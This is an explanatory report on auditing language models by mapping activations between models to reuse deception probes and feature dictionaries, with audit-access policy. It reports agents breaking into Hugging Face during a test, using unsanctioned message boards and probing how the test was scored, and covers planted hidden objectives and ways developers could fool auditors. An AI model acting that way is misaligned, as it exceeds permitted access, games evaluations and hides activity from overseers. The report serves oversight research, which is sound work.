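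The paired results suggest an approximate ceiling for unpaired methods. Mini-vec2vec and GeoWarP both look for the rotation that Procrustes would find if the pairs were known. In Sadeghi and Becker's tests, the Procrustes rotation retained 80% to 95% of a probe's performance in most comparisons. An unpaired method that found that rotation would probably do about as well.

In practice, it would find a less accurate one. Mini-vec2vec's mapped embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.49 to 0.71 with the correct ones. If the errors were spread evenly across all directions and the probe's scores followed a bell curve within each class, a probe with an AUROC of 0.96 would drop to between 0.72 and 0.83. It could do far worse if the errors were concentrated on the probe's direction.

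Steering hardly matters here because an auditor who lacks pairs usually has only stored activations from a model they can't run. But this also means they can't test a borrowed tool by steering the target and watching how its answers change.

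## What makes a map inaccurate, and how to check it

An accurate alignment map can exist only if the two models arrange their inputs in similar ways. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that these arrangements become more alike as models improve, even if one model learns from text and the other from images. They called this the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, in reference to Plato's ideal forms, because the models would be converging on a single representation of the reality behind their data. In 2026, several groups disputed the extent of this similarity.

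### How closely models agree

The original evidence came from 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions, as Koepke, Zverev and colleagues recount in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026). For each image and caption, Huh and colleagues found the image's ten nearest neighbours in an image model and the caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model, then measured how much the two lists overlapped. The overlap is 1 if the lists always match and about 0.01 by chance. It was higher for better language models.

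Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that similarity scores can rise without any real agreement. Some measures, including linear CKA, give even unrelated models scores above zero, and these scores are higher when the models are wide and the inputs are few. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances to get a high score by chance. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs many times, recomputed the score each time, and counted only the part of the real score that was above nearly all the shuffled scores.

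After this correction, the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability across 204 pairs of image and language models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between neighbour overlap and ability stayed near 0.85. In pairs with more capable language models, the two models' representations were more similar in which inputs were neighbours, but not in how far apart the inputs were. If this were also true of two language models, it would be a serious problem for Gromov-Wasserstein transport, which relies on distances.

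Koepke and colleagues doubt that image and language models agree even on close neighbours. In a collection of 1,024 images, the ten nearest to a given image may be only loosely related to it because nothing closer is available. When the researchers searched 15 million images and captions, the overlap between the neighbours chosen by one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With so many candidates, the image model might pick cars in the same pose while the language model picks captions about the same make of car. The overlap stayed stable when the researchers compared the nearest 1% of each collection, so the models agree on broad categories.

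*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) attributes the conflicting results to groups testing different kinds of agreement. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis claims a very strong kind, but its main evidence, neighbour overlap, measures a weak one. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also separates the relations between inputs from their exact distances, and its subtitle summarises the conclusion as "Structure over Geometry".

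Most of this dispute is about comparing image models with language models, but an auditor usually compares two language models, which agree much more closely. Koepke and colleagues gave six language models captions for images of the same kind of object and ranked the distances between the captions in each model. The rankings correlated at 0.94 to 0.98, even across model families. This suggests that good maps between language models exist, but two models could agree on descriptions of dogs and still represent honesty differently.

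### A disputed proof

Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, prove a version of the hypothesis for joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). A JEPA learns from pairs of related inputs, such as two photographs of one scene. Training pulls the two embeddings in each pair together while keeping the embeddings as a whole spread out. According to the theorem, JEPAs trained on different kinds of data learn the same representation up to a rotation, provided that:

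- each input fully determines the state of the world it shows
- the models' training pairs connect the same states equally often
- the training problem has only one solution, apart from rotations of it

Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, replies that the last condition generally fails if both inputs in every pair show the same state. Suppose the world has three equally common scenes (a beach, a kitchen and a street) and each model describes a scene with one number. One model could assign the scenes 1, −1 and 0, and another 1, 1 and −2. After rescaling, both are perfect solutions because each gives the same number to any two photographs of the same scene, but the two models' numbers have a correlation of zero.

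If some pairs connect different but related scenes, the theorem can still hold, but someone has to show that the solution is unique. Li adds that good agreement after fitting a rotation shows only that some rotation lines up the two sets of embeddings, not that the solution is unique.

Chat models learn mainly by predicting the next token. Balestriero and LeCun treat this as a JEPA with poorly chosen pairs, each made of the start of a document and its continuation. They report that a 109-million-parameter text model trained on better pairs had a neighbour overlap of 0.184 with the image model DINOv2, compared with 0.154 for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. This supports their view that the choice of pairs matters, but it doesn't guarantee that two chat models will agree, so an auditor has to measure agreement between the specific models being compared.

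### Texts unlike the audited use

A map can be accurate on the texts used to fit it but inaccurate on those the auditor wants to examine. Sadeghi and Becker's maps explained much less of the variation on truthfulness and sentiment texts than on Wikipedia sentences, and vec2vec did far worse on medical records than on Wikipedia passages. A higher error rate on texts from the audited use than on new texts similar to the fitting texts suggests this problem.

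An auditor without pairs can't measure this gap, but they can check whether the mapped activations are close to real activations from the reference model. If many aren't, that suggests the two samples cover different material. However, an unpaired method may hide the problem by matching activations that have no true counterpart.

One remedy is to leave some points unmatched. When Kapoor and colleagues allowed this, their method picked the correct one of two simulated models, which it had failed to do when every neuron had to be matched. This might also help with stored activations from unfamiliar conversations, though these experiments matched neurons rather than texts.

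### Features that only the target has

Researchers use a *crosscoder* to find features that one model has and another lacks. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that is trained on two models and has to reconstruct the activations of both from one list of features. Jiralerspong and Bricken modified this design by reserving some features for each model alone. They trained their version on 100 million pairs of activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

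One of the features reserved for Qwen was for alignment with Chinese Communist Party positions. Strengthening it produced propaganda-like answers about Tiananmen Square, and weakening it produced more truthful ones. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. In a comparison of two other models, the researchers found a feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text, a difference they hadn't known about.

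They then tested whether an ordinary linear map could transfer these features. They fitted one between the two models, used it to convert each feature's direction, and steered the other model with the result. A language model judged how similar the effects were in the two models and gave every feature the lowest possible rating. This means only that Llama has no matching direction that controls its behaviour in the same way. It may still know about the Chinese Communist Party's positions.

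Crosscoders also give many false leads. Most of the features they assigned to only one model didn't correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. Results also varied across the five training runs. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five, American exceptionalism in four, and some narrower political features in only two or three.

Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, look for the target's own features in what the reference models can't explain. They proceed as follows:

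1. Train one shared list of features on four open models.
2. Run the same texts through these models and the target, and fit a linear map that rebuilds the target's activations from the shared features.
3. Subtract the rebuilt activations from the real ones.
4. Train a new sparse autoencoder on the remainder.

To test this, they secretly gave Mistral and Qwen models three odd objectives: promoting a fictional dessert brand, Ptolemy's epicycles, or the Flying Spaghetti Monster. In all six cases, the planted objective ranked first among the features in the remainder. On Mistral, neither a sparse autoencoder trained on the target alone nor an ordinary crosscoder ranked it first.

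The shared features still left 59% of the variation unexplained in Mistral and 73% in Qwen, compared with 31% to 53% in the models they were trained on. Some of this remainder has nothing to do with new features. Qwen was also the hardest model to rebuild when it belonged to the training group, partly because a few of its coordinates take extreme values. A clear feature within the remainder is better evidence of new features than the remainder's size, provided that it is active on a recognisable set of texts and changes the target's behaviour when the auditor alters it. The auditor still needs texts that activate the feature, and these may be hard to find for an objective that appears only in rare situations.

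Models seem to share most of what they represent. *SharedSAE* trains one list of features for four models with about a billion parameters each, and it explains 96.6% as much variation as separate autoencoders. All four models use most of the features about equally, although the training encourages this. In *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026), a shared autoencoder keeps 93.8% to 98.8% of the usefulness of separate ones, measured by how well the models still predict text. But these figures are averages, and the few per cent lost could include a feature that is very important to an auditor.

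### Rare features

Suppose one reply in 1,000 is deceptive, and deception accounts for 5% of the variation in the activations for those replies. A map that loses all of this information explains only 0.005 percentage points less of the total variation. Preserving it therefore barely improves the regression's fit, and an auditor who looks only at the average error won't notice that it is missing.

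Balestriero and LeCun's theoretical analysis suggests that the strongest directions in a representation are likely to align between models, but the weakest need not align at all. Koepke and colleagues found this pattern when they compared image and language models. Agreement on distances was 0.75 when they kept only the three strongest directions and fell to 0.55 when they kept all of them. It didn't fall between two models of the same kind of data.

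A map that scores well overall but fails on examples chosen for a rare feature has probably lost that feature. A random sample of 1,000 replies would contain only about one such example, so the auditor has to gather them deliberately and should include some in the texts used to fit the map.

### Activations from a different model

A map can also be accurate for the wrong model, as with a separate embedding endpoint. For example, the developer might supply activations from an earlier version, or from one run without the product's usual instructions. Held-out pairs can't reveal this, because they come from the same model.

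Checking whether a map is accurate requires evidence from outside the map. If the developer returns the model's replies along with its activations, the auditor can compare those replies with the public product's replies to the same prompts. Clear differences are a warning sign, but similar replies don't prove that the activations are genuine, and deliberately altered activations would be even harder to detect.

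### Checks that use pairs

The basic check is to hold back some pairs when fitting the map and see how well it predicts them. The auditor should hold back whole conversations, since tokens from one conversation resemble each other, and should include conversations from the use being audited. Li notes that the error of a fitted rotation shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so four times as many pairs would halve the error that comes from noise. The auditor can also refit the map on half the pairs. If the result barely changes, more pairs won't help much, and the remaining error probably comes from real differences between the models or from the wrong type of map.

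Retrieval tests need difficult candidates, as the fall from 0.135 to 0.008 in larger collections suggests. The auditor can write pairs of nearly identical texts that differ in one fact, such as whether the speaker knows that a statement is false. A useful map should place each activation closer to the correct member of the pair than to the other.

A more direct check is to apply the carried tools to concepts with known answers, such as the language of a text or, as in Wu and Che's experiment, objectives planted in a test model. To check a probe that should reveal something about the target itself, the auditor needs cases where the answer can't be inferred from the text alone. The auditor should also run the reference model's original probe on the same texts. If it does just as well, the test hasn't shown that the map adds anything.

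Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. If a probe catches eight of ten known lies, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

The auditor can find out what chance would produce by shuffling the pairs, refitting the map and testing it again. The test must use held-out pairs, because with 3,000 pairs and a width of 4,096, a linear map can usually fit even shuffled pairs perfectly. Gröger and colleagues used 200 shuffles in their simulations. A map that beats all 200 has a p-value of 1/201, or about 0.005. An auditor who chose the best of many layers has to repeat that choice for every shuffle, or the comparison will favour the real map. Beating shuffled maps is only a minimum requirement, since a map that captures only topics would do so easily.

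Finally, the auditor can fit several maps independently, using different texts or random starts, and compare the probe scores they give for the same activations. If two maps disagree about whether a reply is deceptive, at least one is wrong. Agreement doesn't rule out a shared mistake, which could arise, for example, if the lies in both sets of texts were longer than the honest answers.

### Why a good fit can't certify an unpaired map

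An auditor without pairs can't use most of these checks, and a wrong map can perfectly pass the three they can use. These measure how much the map distorts distances, whether the mapped activations have a similar distribution to the reference activations, and whether mapping each activation there and back returns it to where it started.

In the earlier example of four reviews, the matching that swapped praise with complaints corresponds to a map that sends (x, y) to (−y, x) instead of (y, −x):

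| Review | Activation in the target | Correct map | Probe score | Wrong map | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal praise | (−1, 3) | (3, 1) | 3 | (−3, −1) | −3 |
| Casual praise | (2, 2) | (2, −2) | 2 | (−2, 2) | −2 |
| Formal complaint | (−2, −2) | (−2, 2) | −2 | (2, −2) | 2 |
| Casual complaint | (1, −3) | (−3, −1) | −3 | (3, 1) | 3 |

The wrong map preserves every distance and produces exactly the same four points as the correct one. It also has an exact inverse, so the round-trip error is zero, but it reverses every probe score.

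Even a near-symmetry in the data can make a wrong map score almost as well as the right one on these measures. NGMA, for example, matched faces to their mirror images. Comparing the averages and covariances of the two clouds doesn't help either. Balestriero and LeCun prove that these statistics can't identify the rotation between two *whitened* representations, in which every direction has the same variance and no two directions are correlated.

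Repeating the alignment is also less reassuring without pairs. Syrota and colleagues ran plain Gromov-Wasserstein transport on simulated points on a sphere, where they knew the correct rotation. In each setting with up to 256 points, between four and eight of the ten runs ended more than 90 degrees away from it, so an auditor can't assume that most runs are right. The researchers also propose a test of whether points in different places can be told apart by their distances to the rest of the data. In simulations, the test did not wrongly pass either of two symmetric distributions, but it has limited power to confirm that points can be told apart when they can.

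If the round trip fails or the runs disagree, the auditor has good reason to reject the map. Good results on both checks aren't enough to accept it. For that, the auditor also needs some outside information, such as a few known pairs or the topics of some stored conversations.

### Causal tests

If the developer lets the auditor change the target's activations while it runs, the auditor can test whether the map carries information that the models use. The simplest test is to steer the target with a vector translated through the map. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a sycophancy direction from Llama, translated it through the features their crosscoder found in both Llama and Qwen, and added the result to Qwen, which then became sycophantic in a very similar way. Wu and Che removed the planted features they had found, and the models stopped pursuing the planted objectives. Successful steering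 doesn't validate a probe for the same concept, though, because the best direction for steering may not be the best for probing.

*Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) describes a more precise test that transfers one piece of information at a time. In one task, a small network reads a number of items and then must give the same number of responses. Suppose one network has read three items and another seven. The method rotates each network's activation so that the count occupies its own set of coordinates, then copies those coordinates from the first network into the second. If the rotations line up the two networks' counts, the second should now give three responses instead of seven.

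This can be stricter than checking whether a stitched hybrid works. Grant shows that a stitch can use directions that don't affect the sending model's behaviour, so a hybrid may succeed even if the two models solve the task differently. Grant also offers a version for when researchers can record one system but not change it, as with a brain. An auditor with read-only access would be in the same position. Most of the experiments used small networks that perform counting tasks, so the method's value for auditing large chat models is still uncertain.

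### How errors become false alarms

A modest loss of accuracy can make a probe for rare behaviour much less useful. For illustration, suppose an auditor examines 10,000 replies, 10 of which are deceptive.

| | Probe built in the target | Probe carried from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive replies flagged | 90% | 80% |
| Honest replies flagged | 5% | 15% |
| True alarms | 9 | 8 |
| False alarms | about 500 | about 1,500 |
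| Flagged replies to read for each true alarm | about 57 | about 190 |

The carried probe misses only one more deceptive reply, but it triples the false alarms. That increase is realistic, since ranking errors became roughly two to four times as common when Sadeghi and Becker carried probes between models.

The usual test, with equal numbers of deceptive and honest replies, would hide the problem. If there were 100 of each, the carried probe would flag 80 deceptive replies and 15 honest ones, so 84% of its alarms would be correct, compared with only about 0.5% among the 10,000 replies. The auditor should therefore report the two error rates separately and calculate the number of false alarms from the share of replies they expect to be deceptive.

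Even the carried probe cuts the number of replies to read from 10,000 to about 1,500 while keeping eight of the ten deceptive ones. This could be worthwhile if people or other models can check the flagged replies. To rely on the alarms with less checking, the auditor would have to raise the threshold and would then miss more deception. To raise no more than eight false alarms, the probe could flag at most 0.08% of honest replies. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3,700 honest replies without a single false alarm.

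## How much access audits need, and what the rules should ask for

Auditors usually want more access to a model than its developer wants to give, so anyone writing audit rules needs to know how much each kind of access adds to an audit. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured this in three simulated audits.

### What each kind of access adds

In each audit, Goyal and colleagues trained a small neural network, the probe, to act as the auditor. They varied how many queries it could use, how many parameters it had and how much of the target model it could access. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the target's answer. Higher levels added the scores behind the answer and then the hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output.

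One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of various sizes. Access to the hidden layers lowered the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. Using more queries (up to 100) lowered it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. The gap depends only on the model's outputs, so an auditor with enough outputs needs little else.

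Another task was to catch a dishonest developer who answers the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to give the opposite prediction with about the same confidence. A probe given only the prediction did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50, however much data it had. On average, adding the score behind the prediction raised the AUROC by 0.08, the last hidden layer by 0.06, the middle one by almost nothing and the first one by 0.05. The first layer probably helps because it keeps details of the input that later layers lose. Together, these gains bring the average AUROC to only about 0.69.

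Only the third task, detecting lies, used language models. The researchers took transcripts of four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters from Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and dishonest replies. In these transcripts, a user asks whether a statement is true, and the system prompt, which comes before the user's message, instructs the model either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the system prompt.

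| AUROC for detecting lies | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |

On average, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Extra data partly made up for missing access, but a probe with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers still did slightly worse than a probe with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer.

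The benefit also depended on the model. Using only the text of the reply, the probe scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma. Full access raised those scores by 0.21 and 0.08. Deeper layers kept helping only on Mistral. A rule based on tests of Gemma could therefore give auditors of Mistral too little access.

These results don't show that auditors can ignore the middle layers. Each level of access included all the previous ones, so the experiment measured what a middle layer adds when the probe already has the last one. It didn't test a middle layer alone. An auditor with a map may also need middle layers because many of the reference model's tools were built there.

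The results may be good news for auditors who have access to full logits, which determine the final hidden state up to a linear map. The experiment didn't test this, because its probes were given only an eight-number summary of the log probabilities.

### Lies the probe wasn't trained on

The scores above are for the kind of lie the researchers trained the probes on. When they tested the same probes on other kinds, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new setting, a model denies knowing something when the user states a harmful purpose. In another, it picks a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions. The Llama and Mistral probes did no better than chance in the second, scoring 0.49 and 0.47.

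More access and more data sometimes lowered scores. In the setting where the model picks a different answer, scores were highest with log probabilities alone and fell slightly when the probe also used hidden layers. Adding transcripts beyond about 560 generally raised scores on the familiar lies but lowered them on new ones. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes were partly detecting the instruction to lie, which is absent when a model lies for other reasons.

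When Sadeghi and Becker carried a truthfulness probe from Llama to Qwen, its AUROC fell by about 0.09. In a separate test, moving to new kinds of lie lowered AUROC by 0.32. The comparison is rough because the tests used different models and data, but it suggests that an auditor with a limited budget may gain more from a wider range of example lies than from a more accurate map.

The auditor may not need a map at all. With one hidden layer and 100 labelled transcripts, a probe trained directly on the target reached 0.92 on familiar lies. An auditor who can set the system prompt can produce such transcripts in an afternoon. A map is more useful for tools that take a lot of work to rebuild, such as a labelled SAE or a large collection of probes for kinds of deception that are hard to provoke. One map can transfer all of them. With or without a map, the auditor needs activations for inputs they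 choose, so a rule can grant this access without specifying the method.

### The case for deeper access

Researchers have disagreed about how much access auditors need at a minimum. As Goyal and colleagues recount, Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur argued in 2024 that auditors need at least black-box access. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that year that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Others think the right level of access depends on the question the auditor is trying to answer, and the three simulated audits support this view.

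The best-known evidence for deeper access is an auditing game, described by Samuel Marks and colleagues in 2025, in which auditors had to work out a language model's hidden objective. A team with access to the model's weights and training data found it, while a team that could only use the model through an API (a programming interface that returns the model's outputs) did not.

The game shows that access can decide whether an audit succeeds, but not which kind of access mattered. Training data can reveal an objective without any study of activations. A mapped audit would give the auditor activations but no training data, so it might not have succeeded. Goyal and colleagues also cite a study by Avi Parrack and colleagues in which deception probes that used a model's internals only slightly outperformed methods that didn't.

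Brundage and colleagues argue more broadly that many details that bear on safety are legitimately confidential, but that the public has good reason to distrust companies that check their own work. They therefore propose that independent auditors see the confidential material and publish conclusions, as financial auditors do. Besides model internals, the material could include training processes, records of decisions and interviews with staff.

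They define four levels of assurance. The lowest, AAL-1, matches the best of current practice, and they recommend it for all frontier developers. AAL-2 involves more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements, and they want the leading developers to reach it soon. They consider the top two levels infeasible for now, and only the highest would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. An auditor using a map would therefore have to take some things on trust, including that the activations are genuine.

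### Why companies resist

According to Goyal and colleagues, companies resist access mainly to protect trade secrets and private information. Even ordinary API access can let outsiders infer features of a model, extract some of its training data, find ways around its safeguards, or *distil* it (train a cheaper model on its outputs). A rule should consider how much access to activations would add to each of these risks, because the increase differs from one to another.

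Activations reveal trade secrets. A single vector reveals the model's width, and access to every layer also reveals the number of layers. A developer could keep that number secret by giving auditors access to only a few layers, as long as it didn't disclose their exact positions.

Distillation is probably the most serious concern, because activations give someone training a copy much more information than text does. But the risk depends on how many activations the developer hands over. In a model of width 4,096, one activation is about 8 kilobytes at the usual precision, so the last-token activations for 1,000 prompts come to 8 megabytes per layer. If each prompt has 1,000 tokens and the auditor gets the activations for every token, the total is 8 gigabytes per layer. A developer could hand over only the activations that the agreed tools need and forbid the auditor to train other models on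 them.

Privacy is a strong objection to releasing activations from stored conversations, but a much weaker one when the auditor writes the prompts or takes them from public sources. Withholding activations doesn't remove the existing risk that a model will reproduce private training data.

### What laws and commitments require

California's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". Goyal and colleagues explain that the law defines these narrowly, in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The law therefore didn't require OpenAI to report the July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test.

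Laws that require audits or similar assessments tend to cover particular uses. Goyal and colleagues list New York City's 2021 law on automated hiring tools, a 2026 California law on children's use of companion chatbots, and the EU's Digital Services Act. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require audits of frontier AI companies.

In the United States, the main promise is a voluntary accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed with President Trump in September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company promised internal controls, an "independent external auditor" to assess whether those controls work, and a board committee to review the auditor's reports. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally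 binding' safety commitments* (Duball) adds that the controls should monitor models' "capabilities and alignment", and that the White House announced no means of enforcement.

The companies have since agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company will do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
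| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The list sets a date for hiring an auditor but none for finishing an audit, and it sets no minimum level of access. Because the auditors' job is to assess controls, they might never examine a model's internals. That would be a serious gap if a company's controls include probes that monitor activations, since nobody can check such a probe properly just by reading documents about it. The standards due in January could specify what auditors may see, but each company will write its own.

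### The review of OpenAI's agent incident

The terms of access can vary a lot within a single review, as one recent investigation shows. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in detail.

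The researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions for the review, one of which OpenAI had added. OpenAI also set the period under review, from 26 June to 13 July. Those dates excluded unsanctioned message boards that agents had used during training since May, and a break-in to OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. The review also did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

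The original plan was for two days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out the sample's limitations, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total. On the last visit, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts that matched a much simpler search for any use of the main message board. METR writes that the later visits substantially deepened its understanding and led it to revise the report. If the review had ended after two days, OpenAI's choice of transcripts would have shaped the findings much more.

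In other ways, the access was generous. The transcripts included the agents' full written reasoning, which developers often hide from customers. OpenAI also provided about $400,000 worth of free model use, which the researchers needed because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They concluded from the transcripts that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. They reached that conclusion without activations, so a mapped audit isn't the only way to study a model's motives.

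But they couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls it a research prototype that the company never intended to release. OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

This would have ruled out studying the model's activations, although the transcripts could have made that possible. Goyal and colleagues obtained their activations by replaying stored transcripts through the models that wrote them. This recovers what the model computed at the time, apart from small rounding differences. OpenAI could have replayed the agents' transcripts the same way, on isolated machines with no tools connected. An auditor could then have checked whether the agents' activations agreed with their written reasoning.

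OpenAI also had the right to remove non-public information from the published report. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. METR states that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions. It also admits that some of its drafting and redaction decisions were affected by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. It stands by its findings and considers the review an excellent precedent. But an auditor who depends on being invited back has a reason to soften its criticism, and a legal right of access would weaken that reason.

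### Ways to grant access to activations

A developer could let an auditor use its model's activations in at least four ways. No published audit seems to have tried all four, so the comparison below is an inference from how alignment maps work.

| Arrangement | What the auditor receives | Main risk to the developer | Main risk to the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few layers through an API | Activations | Copying or leaks | Activations from the wrong model |
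| Work at the developer's offices | Activations, but only on site | Staff time and leaks by individuals | Too little time |
| A secure enclave | Agreed results only | Flaws in the enclave | Errors that are hard to investigate |
| Tools that the developer runs | Scores only | Very little | False or selective scores |

An API is the most convenient option for auditors. They can fit a map, find a problem, write new prompts and try again the same day. They can also repeat the checks whenever the developer updates the model. But developers are least likely to accept this option, because the activations leave their control.

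Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some information only to part of the audit team, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. This would suit the early stages of a mapped audit, when the auditor needs to compare many layers and investigate failures. The auditor would have to bring the reference model and its tools, or run them on the developer's machines. Six days might be enough to fit a linear map on a few thousand texts, but testing the tools would take longer.

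A *secure enclave* is a protected part of a processor that runs a program without letting the machine's owner read or change it. The chip can also sign a statement that identifies the program, which is known as attestation. For a mapped audit, it could work like this:

1. The developer loads the target in encrypted form, and the auditor loads the reference model, its tools and the prompts.
2. The enclave runs both models on the prompts, fits the map and applies the tools.
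3. It releases only the results that both sides have agreed on, such as probe scores and error rates.
4. The chip signs a record of the program and a *hash* of the target's weights, a short code that would almost certainly change if the weights did.

The enclave would keep each side's secrets from the other. Ben Bucknall, Robert Trager and Michael Osborne argued in 2025 that effective outside evaluation of closed models needs this kind of mutual privacy. But a large model runs on many processors, and the enclave would have to protect all of them. Without seeing the activations, the auditor would also find it harder to work out why a map had failed.

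If the developer runs the tools itself, it can keep every activation private, and for a linear probe this requires surprisingly little. As before, the rows of T and R are the two models' centred activations on the auditor's texts, and ridge regression gives the map M = (TᵀT + λI)⁻¹TᵀR. A probe w gives these texts the scores s = Rw in the reference, so the carried probe is

Mw = (TᵀT + λI)⁻¹TᵀRw = (TᵀT + λI)⁻¹Tᵀs

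The last expression contains neither R nor w, so the auditor can send the developer only the texts and one score for each, and the developer can compute the carried probe from its own activations. In the four-review example, the reference's sentiment scores were 3, 2, −2 and −3. With λ = 0, the formula gives (0, 1), the correct probe in the target.

The formula also shows that carrying a probe through a linear map is the same as training a new probe on the target to imitate the scores of the reference's probe. If those scores are misleading on the fitting texts, the carried probe will learn to give misleading scores too.

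This arrangement reveals little as long as the auditor uses few probes. With 50 probes, the auditor gets 50 numbers for each activation, which itself contains thousands. An SAE would reveal more, because the auditor could use its thousands of feature values to rebuild much of the activation. To prevent this, the developer would have to limit its reports to a few chosen features.

The weakness is that the auditor has to trust the developer's numbers. The developer can also guess which concept the auditor is looking for by reading the texts with the highest scores. It could then train the model so that the probe no longer detects that concept. Auditors could make the concept harder to guess by also sending scores for many unrelated concepts.

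As a sensible compromise, the auditor could fit and test the map on site, with full access to the relevant layers, then leave the carried probes with the developer. The developer would run the probes on later conversations and return the scores, and the auditor would make surprise visits to check some of them against the activations.

### Terms for a mapped audit

A rule shouldn't require activations for every audit. Goyal and colleagues recommend deciding on access, data and computing power together for each type of audit, and their fairness results show that outputs are sometimes enough. The terms below are for audits that use borrowed tools to look for deception or other hidden features. They are inferences from experiments on open models, and no regulator has adopted them.

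**The auditor chooses the inputs.** This is the most important term because it gives the auditor paired data, which makes unpaired methods unnecessary. The auditor should be able to set the system prompt, submit whole conversations and replay the target model's past replies. A deception audit needs activations from the replies as well as the prompts, because the lie occurs in the reply.

The number of inputs should depend on the tool. About 1,000 prompts were enough for Sudakov and colleagues, but Puri and colleagues' search for individual neurons worked far better with 50,000 texts. An allowance of 50,000 inputs would cover both methods, and a developer worried about copying could return only one activation for most of them.

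**The agreement should identify each layer** and the exact point within it, such as before or after normalisation. "Access to internals" is too vague, because a developer could satisfy it with the final layer alone. The auditor needs a band of layers around the depth at which the reference model's tools work, since one layer often corresponds to several in another model. For tools built halfway through the reference model, that might mean layers 26 to 34 of a 60-layer target. The last layer is also worth adding because it helped so much with detecting lies.

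If the developer wants to hide the number of layers, it could let the auditor test a wider selection of layers under code names and choose the best ones. The developer would then have to keep the names and scaling the same throughout the audit.

**The developer doesn't know which pairs are for testing.** A developer that can recognise the held-out test prompts can treat them differently. Vadlamani and colleagues give Volkswagen's emissions scandal as an example of gaming a test. The auditor should therefore mix the fitting and test prompts at random, submit them together, and finalise the map before looking at the test results.

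The agreement should allow enough test prompts for a useful answer. With 300 prompts, a retrieval accuracy of 0.80 has a margin of error of about ±0.045. That is precise enough to judge the map as a whole, but testing a probe that detects rare behaviour takes thousands of replies. The auditor also needs permission to test several kinds of lie, because probes did badly on kinds they weren't trained on.

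**The developer proves that the activations come from the deployed model.** No method yet does this completely. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that providers can update a model without telling anyone, and list proving a model's version with only black-box access as an unsolved problem. Investigators with full access can hash and sign the weights. If the developer signed a hash of the weights at the start and end of an audit, auditors could tell whether the audited weights had changed, but not whether customers were using the same weights.

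The auditor could test that link with surprise checks:

1. Send prompts through an ordinary customer account, and save the replies.
2. Later, ask the developer to replay those conversations through the audited model and return its activations and token probabilities.
3. Compare the probabilities with the saved replies. If the replay gives the likeliest token a probability of 0.9 at each of 1,000 positions, that token should appear in the saved replies at about 900 of them.

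A count of 850 would be about five standard deviations too low, which would suggest that a different model wrote the replies. For this test to work, the auditor has to know how the product chooses among likely tokens, and the replay has to include any hidden instructions and reasoning.

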